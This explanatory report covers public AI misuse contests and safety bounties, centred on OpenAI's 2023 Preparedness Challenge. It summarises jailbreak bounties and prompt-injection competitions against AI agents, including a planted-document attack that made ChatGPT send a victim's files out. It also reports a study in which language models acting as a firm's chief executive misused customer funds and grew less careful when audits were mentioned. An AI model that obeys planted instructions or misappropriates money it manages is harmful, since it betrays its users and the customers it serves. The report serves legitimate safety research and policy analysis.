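# Public challenges and bounties that ask for new ideas about AI misuse

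## What these public calls ask for

AI companies and contest organisers sometimes ask the public how a person could misuse an AI system, and pay for the best answers. Some calls reward a written description, while others reward a demonstration against a particular model, such as the trained system behind a chatbot. The practice borrows from the bug bounty, in which a software firm pays outsiders who find and report security flaws in its products. In a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Patrick Levermore called the AI version a "safety bounty", a programme that pays members of the public for the issues they find in powerful machine-learning systems, instead of paying testers a salary.

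Some developers now issue such calls routinely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of one public attack competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and then a three-week bounty with a large prize.

### Why developers ask outsiders

Developers choose what to test their models for before release by starting from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, with what resources and to whom. One threat model in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the severe-risk policy of ChatGPT developer OpenAI, concerns a novice with a basic technical background who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI derives a capability threshold from this threat model, which a model reaches if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021. OpenAI's tests therefore have to measure how much a model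 helps novices, and a model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards before release.

If nobody has written down a harm, there is no threshold for it, so nobody builds a test for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes evaluations that "test the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling". The risk categories are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

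Other developers work in much the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that nine of them monitor between two and four areas of risk. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on having a process for finding new areas. Amazon and G42 hint that red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures) may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA may test for "emerging risks", but no company commits to a method for finding them. The study covered only the policies, so it is much stronger evidence of written commitments than of what staff do in practice. OpenAI, for example, ran a public contest in 2023 as part of what it called an "unknown unknowns" work stream.

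Developers leave some harms off their lists on purpose. OpenAI tracks a category only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to achieve in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. If a contest entrant finds a harm missing from such a list, the developer may have overlooked it or may have considered and dropped it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which, because most of the twelve companies do not explain what they left out.

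A public call is one way to look for the blind spots, alongside paying experts and monitoring real use. The main argument for it is that outsiders may know things that developers don't. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, points out that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings the developers did not foresee.

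### Four kinds of call

| Kind of call | What the entrant hands over | What the organiser hands over | Can it reveal an unlisted kind of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea contest | A written misuse idea, with or without a demonstration | A question, judging criteria and a prize | Yes |
| Open-ended flaw contest | Evidence that a given model misbehaves, and a way to repeat it | A model, rules on scope and a prize | Yes, if the harm shows in the model's behaviour |
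| Fixed-target bounty | An input that makes the model fail a set test | The test, access to the model and a reward | No |
| Live red-teaming event | Many attempts within a limited time | Access to one or more models, feedback and prizes | Only if the rules leave the harm open |

A misuse idea here means a description of how someone could use an AI system to cause harm. In a small example, a person orders goods from online shops, keeps them, and has a chatbot write each shop a different, believable complaint to get a refund.

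An idea contest rewards descriptions like that. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Challenge* of 2023, entrants imagined themselves as malicious actors with unrestricted access to several OpenAI models, then sent in short answers and a PDF of at most three pages. An entry on the refund fraud would be a threat model in prose, describing a person who has a dozen customer accounts and a chatbot, and spends an afternoon writing to shops that refund cheap items without asking for them back. The entrant would estimate the losses and explain why stock letters copied from the web would work less well. The entry could be good even if no model misbehaved. If the organiser's list covers only weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, retail fraud is a new kind of harm, though the judges may well find it too small to reward.

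An open-ended flaw contest rewards any previously unreported harmful behaviour in a given model. OpenAI held one, the *Red-Teaming Challenge*, in August 2025 for gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. The rules on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, allowed each team up to five findings, each with the inputs, the outputs and a means of reproducing them. An entry on refund fraud would consist of records of the model agreeing to invent a broken teapot for each of fifty shops, with a count of how often it agrees. Such a contest can reveal a harm that nobody listed, but only if the harm is visible in what the model does. If the model writes a single refund letter that an honest customer might also want, it has done nothing wrong, and the entrant has no flaw to submit even if the letter is used for fraud.

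In a fixed-target bounty, the organiser sets a test in advance and pays whoever makes the model fail it. The test is often a list of forbidden questions, and entrants submit a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A jailbreak is universal if it works on the whole list. In the protocol in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper on safeguards, participants look for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. OpenAI (2026) also pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat its "predefined biosafety challenge". A bounty on refund fraud would start from, say, eight requests for help with false refund claims. The organiser would learn whether the safeguard holds and might see a new jailbreak technique, but would not discover a new harm, because the organiser named the harm before anyone entered.

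A live red-teaming event is a gathering or online competition where many people attack models for a limited time. What it can reveal depends on the organiser's rules. Several large recent events specify the harm in advance, which makes them close to fixed-target bounties. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition run by the company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The models worked as agents that could take actions with software tools, and entrants tried to plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agents read. The organisers had written 41 scenarios, each with an ordinary task, a place where the attacker could write, and a harmful action to bring about. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, all within those scenarios. The Agent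 Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025, covered in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also asked for specific harmful behaviours and had a prize pool of $171,800.

At DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, the organisers of one challenge asked for flaws that the model card did not capture. A model card is a document that describes what a model is good for and where it falls short. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the winner of the prize for best single submission recounts that the task was to attack the card more than the model. Under those rules, someone could enter the refund fraud by showing that the model helps with false claims more often than a shop would expect from its card. The same weekend's work under Gray Swan's rules would produce a success rate for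 each model on a fraud that the organiser already had in mind.

### Uplift, novelty and information hazard

People committed refund fraud long before chatbots existed, so it matters how much the chatbot adds. This is called uplift, meaning how much more harm an attacker could do with the AI system than with the other tools available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines it similarly, comparing the AI system with documents, search engines and ordinary software. The uplift is close to zero for one letter to one shop, but it may be considerable for a thousand letters that all read differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this sense of the word from the neutral one used in research on human performance, where uplift is any measurable gain from AI access.

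A call that asks about uplift has to specify the date of the tools used for comparison. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical threats relative to the tools available in 2021. Someone who compares the same entry with every tool available today, including free chatbots, will find much less uplift. An organiser who doesn't specify a baseline should expect entrants to pick whichever one makes their idea look strongest.

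An entry is novel if it adds a kind of harm, or a route to harm, that the organiser had not already listed, but organisers have used the word more loosely. Rethink Priorities records that in the 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, OpenAI also counted feedback as novel if it offered ideas for new mitigations or changed the company's view of how likely a known risk was. Such feedback is useful to a developer, but asking for it is different from asking for new harms or routes to harm. Weedon (2025) wrote in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the gpt-oss-20b contest asked for vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, but that it was unclear which ones OpenAI already knew about. Entrants therefore could not check whether their ideas were new to OpenAI.

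Publishing the list would help honest entrants, but it might also help people who want to do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave this problem its usual name in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One type he describes is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Two other types bear more directly on public calls. An idea hazard exists when a general idea creates risk even without details, because a capable person can fill them in. An attention hazard exists when the information is already public and the danger comes from drawing attention to it. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of options to search through, and that a well-focused discussion of the worst ones shortens the search.

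An organiser who asks for the most dangerous plausible ideas, ranks them and publishes the winners comes very close to creating what Bostrom's "Information Hazards" calls an attention hazard, where drawing attention to certain ideas increases the risk that someone will misuse them. Withholding the technical details removes the data hazard but may leave the idea and attention hazards in place. Bostrom does not try to settle how common or serious such harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of the same information.

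### How a misuse idea differs from a software vulnerability

Organisers have borrowed a lot from bug bounties, and it is easy to borrow too much. Security researchers have practised coordinated vulnerability disclosure for about thirty years. As *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) summarises it, the finder tells the software vendor first, and the public hears about the problem only after the vendor has had enough time to deal with it. This works because there is usually a faulty piece of code, a vendor who owns it, and a date when the fix is ready.

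A misuse idea may come with none of these. The 2024 rules of OpenAI's security bug bounty excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and sent people who found them to a separate form. OpenAI (2026) has since opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Entrants whose findings fall outside its listed categories must still show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Refund fraud would probably fail the remediation requirement. The developer could train the model to refuse obvious requests for help with fraud, but it could not remove the model's ability to write complaints without also denying help to customers with real ones. At DEF CON, the winning entry, on unreliable legal advice, led to a new warning in the model card rather than a patch.

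Shops and payment firms are better placed to stop the fraud than the AI company is. A shop can ask for the goods back before it pays, and a payment firm can notice one customer with forty breakages in a month. But the entry goes to whoever ran the contest, who may not pass it on. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a person who finds a flaw common to many models has to report it to each developer separately. *FLARE-AI*, their attempt at a remedy, is a form that can send one report to several recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would route reports to developers and government agencies. At Gray Swan, Dziemian and colleagues did some of this by hand, giving each participating developer the attacks on its own models and giving the full set to government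 AI institutes in Britain and the United States. All of these recipients are better suited to handling flaws in models than fraud against shops.

It is also harder to decide when to publish a misuse idea than a software bug. Someone who finds a bug can usually publish once it is fixed, and OpenAI aims to give permission within 90 days of a report. If a misuse idea has no fix, the organiser has to decide whether to publish it while the harm is still possible.

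Anyone who runs or evaluates one of these calls needs to know how good and how new the entries were, how the organiser screened entrants, and whether the call did more harm than good.

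## OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge of 2023

OpenAI launched the Preparedness Challenge in October 2023, shortly before the UK government's AI Safety Summit, in the same post that introduced its Preparedness team. The team, led by Aleksander Madry, was responsible for assessing the company's most capable models for catastrophic risks. It started with four categories: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model copying itself and keeping itself running). OpenAI used the contest to look for "less obvious areas of concern".

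The challenge is a useful case for anyone planning an idea contest, because OpenAI published the question, the grading criteria and a summary of the results. But it published very little about the entries, so outsiders can't easily tell how good they were.

### The question and the form

OpenAI asked entrants to imagine being malicious actors with unrestricted access to four of its products. These were Whisper, which transcribes speech; Voice, which turns text into speech; GPT-4V, a version of the GPT-4 language model that also accepts images; and DALL·E 3, which makes pictures from descriptions. Entrants had to come up with the "most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse". They could stay within the team's four categories or choose another.

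The access was imaginary. Anyone who wanted to demonstrate an idea had to do it with whatever tools they could already get.

The call included one example, in which a malicious actor uses GPT-4, Whisper and Voice to trick workers at critical infrastructure sites into installing malware and shut down the power grid. This threat model is incomplete because it leaves out who the actor is, what resources they have, and why a person with a telephone could not do the same. But it gave entrants a sense of the scale OpenAI had in mind, and probably nudged some of them towards deception as a method.

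Entrants described their misuse idea in one answer of at most 20 words, another of at most 100, and a linked PDF of no more than three pages. OpenAI refused links that started a download. Entrants then had to imagine that they had joined the Preparedness team and write two more answers, of up to 300 and 150 words. These two answers made up 450 of the 570 words allowed on the form, although the PDF left much more room for the misuse idea.

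That second part makes more sense given that the contest was also a recruiting tool. Its stated purpose was to learn about areas of concern "(and build the team!)", and OpenAI said it would look for job candidates among the top contenders. This is a sensible way for an employer to read many work samples at once, but it makes the contest harder to evaluate. A careful account of a familiar threat might answer the question poorly and still show that the entrant was an excellent candidate, so OpenAI could have benefited from the contest without receiving a single idea that was new to the company.

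OpenAI offered $25,000 in API credits for each of up to ten top submissions, or up to $250,000 in all. The credits pay for use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface, so the prize was worth most to people who were already building with those models. OpenAI accepted entries on a rolling basis until December 31, 2023, and promised to "publish novel ideas and entries".

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework two weeks before the contest deadline. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, dates the framework to December 18, 2023 and lists a process for identifying unknown risks among its contents. The contest was part of the framework's "unknown unknowns" work stream, so OpenAI wrote the call for entries before it published the process that was supposed to use the results.

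### Entries, grading and winners

OpenAI received hundreds of submissions in half a dozen languages. It graded each one on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage, and clarity. The announcement of the winners gives no weights, scores or names of judges.

These four criteria don't quite match the question, because OpenAI had asked for misuse that was "still probable" and none of them covers likelihood directly. Technical rigour may have partly covered it, since an attack that cannot work is not a rigorous proposal. But an attack can be technically sound and still very unlikely, for example because nobody has a motive to carry it out or because an easier method exists. An entrant who explained why someone would carry out the attack had no obvious way to earn points for it.

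"Uniqueness" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an entry differed from the other entries, or that it differed from what OpenAI already knew. Among 300 entries about propaganda, a single entry about ransomware would be unique in the first sense but not the second, because OpenAI already knew about ransomware in 2023. Only the second sense matters for finding blind spots, and adding the four scores together raises further problems for it.

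According to OpenAI, the top submissions combined thoughtful ideas with proofs of concept and described the advantages of their approach over one that used no AI tools. Those comparisons are arguments about uplift and may well have been the most useful part of the winning entries, but the announcement doesn't include any of them.

In the announcement, OpenAI first refers to "our ten winners below", then to the top ten submissions, "some of which are listed below", and lists nine. It does not explain in the main text why the tenth is missing. Perhaps the winner did not want to be named, or OpenAI thought that even the title was hazardous. The second explanation would be reassuring about how OpenAI handled the entries, but there is no evidence for either.

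The nine titles appear below, each with the closest of the four categories from the launch post. The wording is OpenAI's, except that the end of the title about payments is shortened. The matches are based on the titles alone, so a full entry might belong in a different category.

| Title | Closest category in the launch post |
|---|---|
| Precipitating a financial crisis in a strategically important country | None clearly |
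| Identifying private information discussed or released in public settings | None clearly |
| Increasing the likelihood of reverse-engineering classified or sensitive information | None clearly |
| Impeding individuals' ability to access medical care | None clearly |
| Identifying targets for blackmail and scams | Persuasion, loosely |
| Causing plane crashes by accessing radio frequencies and disrupting flight paths | Cybersecurity, loosely |
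| Running prompt injection attacks to elicit dangerous responses | Cybersecurity |
| Operating and scaling cyberattacks that break victims' computers and request payments | Cybersecurity |
| Interfering with patient's medical dosage | None clearly |

The winning entries look quite different from the submissions as a whole. Roughly 70% of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious actors more persuasive, which is about 140 people or more if "hundreds" means at least 200. Their threat models included online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence, but none of the nine winning titles mentions any of these.

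A likely reason is that entries on persuasion were too similar to score well on uniqueness. The winning entries may still have involved persuasion. Their methods aren't clear from the titles, and someone could, for example, try to start a financial crisis by spreading rumours about a bank.

The 70% figure is reasonable evidence that persuasion was what came to mind when people read the call in late 2023, but weak evidence of how dangerous persuasion is compared with other risks. It doesn't represent hundreds of independent forecasts, because everyone had read the same call, with an example built on tricking people and a list of products that included one for synthetic speech. Individualised persuasion also came first in the launch post's list of risks.

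### What OpenAI published, and what winners did next

OpenAI paid for ideas and promised to publish the novel ones, but its results page contained only the titles of nine entries, each with the winner's name, and a paragraph about the trend towards persuasion. One entrant independently posted an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub.

There is a decent case for this restraint. Some of the titles concern aircraft and hospital patients, and it would be a bad idea to publish three pages on how to attack them, with a proof of concept. But OpenAI could have published more than one line by describing the type of attacker, the size of the harm, and which defenders should pay attention, while leaving out the method. For the title about impeding access to medical care, even a sentence on whether the target was a hospital's computers or a patient's trust in doctors would have helped hospitals decide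 whether to worry.

OpenAI also wrote that the exercise "helped us surface new types of risk" and that it could therefore improve its testing and mitigation. The announcement does not identify the new types of risk, or any test or safeguard that came from an entry. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework does not identify them either. In it, OpenAI lists what had informed its thinking over the previous year: its own threat modelling, new capability evaluations, external consultations, publications by outside researchers, and the frameworks of other companies. The "external consultations" may include the contest, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

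It is equally hard to judge the contest as a recruiting exercise. The announcement does not say whether OpenAI hired anyone, and two winners appear to have gone on to work elsewhere. One of them, Chris Cundy, has a Stanford doctorate and is a research scientist at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, according to the staff page *Chris Cundy*, which mentions the prize in a single clause. Cundy's winning entry was about private information in public settings, but the publications on the page mostly deal with other subjects, such as whether developers can detect deception by a model and how easily people can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download.

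The winner OpenAI calls "Claudia Bianccotti" is apparently Claudia Biancotti, an economist and a director at the Bank of Italy. Her ProMarket author biography lists AI safety and cybersecurity among her recent subjects. Her winning idea concerned a financial crisis, and she later published research on AI in finance. For one experiment in *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2025), Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues told language models to act as the chief executive of a fictional firm that trades seashells for its customers, and tested whether the models would take customers' money to pay the firm's debts.

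The models behaved very differently from one another without further prompting. Most were more likely to misuse the money when told that it would bring large gains, and less likely when the prompt simulated punitive regulation. Most became less careful when the prompt mentioned possible internal audits, which the economists had not expected. They suggest that the models may have treated the audits as checks on profits, not legality.

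This paper studies a different threat from the one in the contest. In the experiment, a model misbehaves while doing a job that somebody gave it, whereas the contest asked about a malicious person who uses a model on purpose. Biancotti and colleagues also trace their design to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 and to an earlier experiment on insider trading by a language model. This makes it hard to credit the contest for the paper, but OpenAI did give a prize to someone who kept working on closely related problems, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to find talented people through a contest.

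### Were the ideas new?

Five of the nine titles do not clearly fit any of the launch post's four categories. This appears to support OpenAI's statement that the contest identified new types of risk.

However, the launch post mostly lists things that a model might be able to do, such as persuade people or help with hacking, while most of the titles name a type of damage, such as a financial crisis or a wrong dose. A person could cause a financial crisis by hacking a payment system or by persuading depositors to withdraw their money, and OpenAI was already planning to measure models' hacking and persuasion abilities. One can't tell from a title whether such an entry describes a route to harm that OpenAI had not thought of, which would count as novel, or only a new victim for an old attack.

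OpenAI's list was also deliberately incomplete. The launch post introduced the four categories with "including", and the team presumably had longer notes than it published there. To check the claim of novelty properly, someone would need the internal list from before the contest, the entries, and a record of what the team changed afterwards, all of which OpenAI has if it kept them.

The contest doesn't seem to have added a category to OpenAI's list. The April 2025 framework includes several that the 2023 launch post did not name: AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests) and undermining safeguards. However, these all concern what a model could do in a laboratory or on its own initiative, and none resembles a winning entry. The contest may have changed individual tests within a category such as cybersecurity, but outsiders couldn't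 see whether an entry had inspired a test scenario.

One reason may be that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is both severe and measurable. Tampering with one patient's dose is not nearly severe enough unless an attacker repeats it on an enormous scale. A financial crisis in a large economy would easily be severe enough, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could test whether a model had become capable of causing one, since a bank run can't be reproduced in a laboratory.

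The framework has a separate list of research categories for risks that are not yet ready to be measured this way, and financial crises are not on that list either. A prizewinning idea could be original, well argued and correct, and still have no place in the company's main safety policy. A contest organiser can fix this problem by deciding in advance who will receive the ideas that don't fit.

The 2025 framework's contents list no longer includes a section on unknown unknowns. OpenAI says it chooses risk categories through a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government, but it does not list members of the public. OpenAI has kept running public bounties and contests, as the previous section described, but in describing how it chooses risk categories, it does not commit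 to asking the public again.

### Comparing the titles with later misuse

Another test of the contest is whether any of the ideas came true. Several of the titles resemble later events, though usually less closely than they first seem to.

The title about cyberattacks that demand payment describes ransomware. In a later action plan on cybersecurity, OpenAI cites large-scale ransomware among recent incidents and argues that AI intensifies the threat, for defenders and attackers alike. This matches the title well, but criminals had run ransomware operations for many years before 2023, and anyone who followed the news could have predicted that they would try to use AI for it. The same list includes "critical infrastructure disruption", a phrase broad enough to cover an attack on an airport or a hospital, so it could seem to confirm two or three more of the titles.

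The title is more specific about blackmail and scams than the evidence supports. Jack Stubbs, who investigates criminal use of OpenAI's products for the company, spoke about scams at a company event in October 2025. According to the summary in OpenAI's *AI Detective Series*, most scammers use AI to scale up old tricks rather than invent new methods, and OpenAI had disrupted operations in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Stubbs also linked sextortion, blackmail that uses sexual images, to suicides among teenagers, so the harm in the title is real and serious.

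But the winning title was about *identifying targets*, which is different from scaling up old tricks. Dreazen (2025) recounts in *Event Recap* that Stubbs, a professional scam investigator, got a text message from a Cambodian number offering easy money for "simple tasks". One message proves little, but sending it to a scam investigator looks much more like the old method of texting everybody than a careful search for suitable victims.

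The prompt injection title has a similar problem. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, as in Gray Swan's competition. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) described a demonstration in which researchers used a document with hidden instructions to make ChatGPT search a victim's files and send sensitive information to the attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw after learning of it. Because this was a demonstration by researchers, it was not a recorded case of misuse. The attack was also designed to steal data, whereas the title is about eliciting dangerous responses. In addition, security researchers had been discussing prompt injection for about a year before the contest opened.

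Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned in June 2026 that AI could trigger dangerous financial crises. The Next Web (2026) reported that she called for international rules modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and said that 109 banks had gone through stress tests for AI-powered cyberattacks. Her concern about the same outcome two and a half years later should carry some weight, but a warning does not confirm the earlier forecast. She may have raised the possibility only because people who work at central banks think about financial crises.

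Such matches are weak evidence of foresight because they are only slightly more likely if the entrant had real insight than if the entrant simply named a familiar crime. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an entrant had insight, and the entrant predicted that criminals will use AI in ransomware attacks. Suppose also that this prediction had a 99% chance of coming true if the entrant was insightful and a 95% chance if not. When it comes true, the probability of insight rises only from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%.

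A detailed entry might name an unusual attacker, a method nobody has tried, and a particular weak point. Its scenario might have a 30% chance of coming true if the entrant was insightful, and a 2% chance otherwise. If it comes true, the probability that the entrant was insightful rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact values. Almost all the evidence of insight comes from the details, which OpenAI withheld.

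The number of titles also matters. If each of the nine had an independent 30% chance of matching some later event by luck, the chance of at least one match would be 96%. Someone who reads the list today, knowing the last three years of news, will almost certainly find something that looks like foresight.

If nobody has used AI to crash a plane in the way that a winner described, that hardly counts against the entry. OpenAI asked for catastrophic misuse, and catastrophes are rare. Someone may also have fixed the weakness, perhaps because of the entry, or attackers may need better models than those of 2023. A contest about unlikely disasters should produce many ideas that don't come true within three years. An organiser who judges it by how many do will end up preferring entries about common attacks such as ransomware.

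OpenAI could compare the entries with later cases of misuse much better than any outsider could. It has the full, dated entries, and its investigators see how people misuse its products. For each entry, it could check whether the attacker, the method and the target matched a later case, and publish only how many of the three did. That would reveal little to criminals and give other organisers the first real evidence on whether such contests can predict misuse.

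### What became of persuasion

When OpenAI announced the winners, it responded to the most popular topic among entrants by saying that it was studying how AI affects persuasiveness and hoped to share more soon. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the change came right before the company released its o3 model.

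OpenAI gives two reasons for leaving persuasion out of the framework. It says the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also says many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws that help people trace the origin of AI-generated content. The company doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails. The most likely is the requirement that a harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy, because radicalisation and polarisation usually build up over months and years, which leaves time to respond. Persuasion may also fail the requirement that older tools couldn't have caused the harm in the same way. Political propaganda is very old, so anyone who wants to track it would have to argue that AI changes its scale or cost enough to make it a new problem.

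In its announcement of the update, OpenAI said it would replace the old category with its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. Fortune (2025) noted that part of this is monitoring how people use the models after release.

Timing is the main issue for someone who worries about persuasion, because the framework no longer has a persuasion threshold that would oblige OpenAI to add safeguards before release. OpenAI can enforce its ban on political campaigning only after it notices a violation, and by then the violator has already used the model. The counterargument is that real influence operations are easier to study than laboratory tests of persuasion, and that investigators can find and stop them before they do severe damage. Which approach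 is safer depends on how quickly persuasion causes harm, and OpenAI has published no evidence from the contest about that.

The 2025 framework still mentions a form of persuasion under long-range autonomy, one of its research categories. That category includes a model's ability to carry out social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information) during a long attack that no human directs. The example in the 2023 call, in which a person uses AI to trick infrastructure workers, would fall outside the category because a human directs it, but it might fit under cybersecurity. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation.

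The contest sought less obvious concerns, and 70% of entrants raised the most obvious one, persuasion. It was already on OpenAI's list when the contest began, so their entries could add detail but not a new category. In that sense, OpenAI did not really ignore them. Still, it is awkward that the company asked the public what to worry about, heard this answer far more often than any other, and then removed persuasion from its main policy on severe risks without explaining what it had learned from the entries. People who enter future contests would like to know that someone will at least respond to their arguments, even if only to disagree.

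In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which ran the contest, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the company had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

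Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold responsibility for particular subjects. This may work well for known risks, but an idea contest is supposed to find new ones. The three subjects with a named research leader at OpenAI are now hacking, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI, so an entry about a financial crisis or a hospital might not clearly belong to any of them.

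## Writing the question and setting the prize

### Choosing a purpose

OpenAI used the Preparedness Challenge to look for both new risks and new staff, which made the results hard to interpret. An organiser who settles on one main purpose will find later choices much easier. The usual purposes are finding new kinds of harm, collecting more examples of known ones, recruiting, and producing public evidence that a risk is real.

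Ideas about new kinds of harm are probably the hardest to get. In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Levermore expected only a "small number of novel insights" from paying the public, and doubted that any single entry would make a system much safer.

Levermore was more hopeful about large numbers of familiar examples. If 400 of 1,000 entrants get through a model's safeguards the same way, it is probably easy for criminals too, and the developer knows what to work on first. An organiser who wants such examples should ask each entrant for several examples of one flaw, as a researcher recommended to Levermore after the ChatGPT Feedback Contest.

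A recruiter needs work samples that are easy to compare, so giving every entrant the same task helps. Someone who wants public evidence needs demonstrations that a legislator can follow, and the right to publish them.

Organisers usually discover late that they chose the wrong purpose for a challenge. They may have hoped to learn about new harms but received three hundred polished examples of old ones, or they may have wanted to persuade a parliament but collected material that the company's lawyers won't release.

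### Three programme models from 2023

Levermore wrote the report between January and June 2023, when only Twitter and OpenAI had run bounties for harms caused by AI. Its prizes and costs are therefore informed guesses, based on interviews and the software industry. Levermore recommended three models, listed here with the favourite first.

| Model | Who runs it | Access | Suggested prize | Estimated cost |
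|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards tied to capability tests | An independent evaluator | Models the public can already use | $1,000 to $1 million | $500,000 and four months of staff time |
| Panel-judged contest | The developer | Models the public can already use | $100 to $10,000 | $50,000 and 1.5 months |
| Trusted testers on private systems | The developer with an outside partner | Unreleased models, perhaps with extra tools | Up to $100,000 | $260,000 and four months |

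In the capability-test model, an evaluator publishes a list of dangerous tasks that nobody has yet shown a model can do, and pays anyone who gets a model to do one. Levermore expected nobody to win the top prize. The evaluator should get the developer's agreement beforehand, or the developer may ban entrants' accounts for attempting the listed tasks.

A panel-judged contest is cheaper and quicker to set up. The developer broadly describes what it wants, and a panel decides which entries deserve money. Levermore thought it would suit enthusiasts who would attack models for fun anyway.

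For the trusted-tester model, Levermore imagined about twenty people who pass a skills test and a background check, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and spend a week with an unreleased model. Travel and lodging would cost $60,000 and prizes about $200,000. The staffing estimate is less reliable, because its items add up to six months but the stated total is four. For the panel-judged contest, the items add up to one month but the stated total is 1.5 months. It is safer to use the larger number in each case when borrowing these budgets.

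Organisers have since tried versions of all three. Panels judged both OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge and its gpt-oss-20b contest, and both had much bigger prize pools than Levermore suggested. The agent challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute in spring 2025 comes closest to the capability-test model. Gray Swan (2025) released 44 harmful behaviours in four waves, and entrants tried to produce them in 22 unnamed models. But those behaviours were ones an agent should refuse, whereas Levermore wanted to find out what models can do.

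OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) combined two of the approaches. It set a fixed test of ten questions about biological and chemical safety, but people had to apply to take part. The test measured whether safeguards held, not whether the model had a dangerous capability.

Developers also give trusted outsiders early access without running a contest. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked with unfinished versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. Google's bugSWAT, an invitation-only hacking event, is closer to a bounty, but its findings are mostly security flaws.

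### How broad to make the question

A broad question lets entrants propose harms that the organiser never thought of, but it leaves them guessing about what will win. Organisers of other AI prizes told Levermore that talented people put much more time into a contest with precise criteria. Established researchers are also less willing to trust a panel's taste. So an organiser looking for new ideas has to accept some vagueness, and may lose the people best placed to have them.

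Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, suggested a way round this to Levermore. Entrants first propose a kind of flaw they think they can demonstrate. The organiser reviews the proposal and, if it looks valuable, promises a specific sum for a successful demonstration. The question stays open-ended, but nobody has to do weeks of work before learning whether the organiser cares about the subject. The organiser has to do an extra round of reading, and the method works best for flaws that someone can demonstrate in a model, because a proposal for a purely written idea already contains most of the entry.

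If the question is too broad, the judges will have to compare entries as different as a bank run and a leaked email, with no principled way to rank them. If it is too narrow, every successful entry will match something already on the organiser's list.

Any example printed in the call also narrows the question. Readers may copy its method and change the target, or take it as a hint about what the judges like. The example in the Preparedness Challenge involved deception, and most entrants emphasised persuasion, as OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* reports. This looks like anchoring, in which people's answers stay close to the first one they see, but every entrant saw the same example, so there is no comparison group to show whether it caused the pattern. Many people might have written about persuasion anyway, since fluent prose was the most visible feature of chatbots in 2023.

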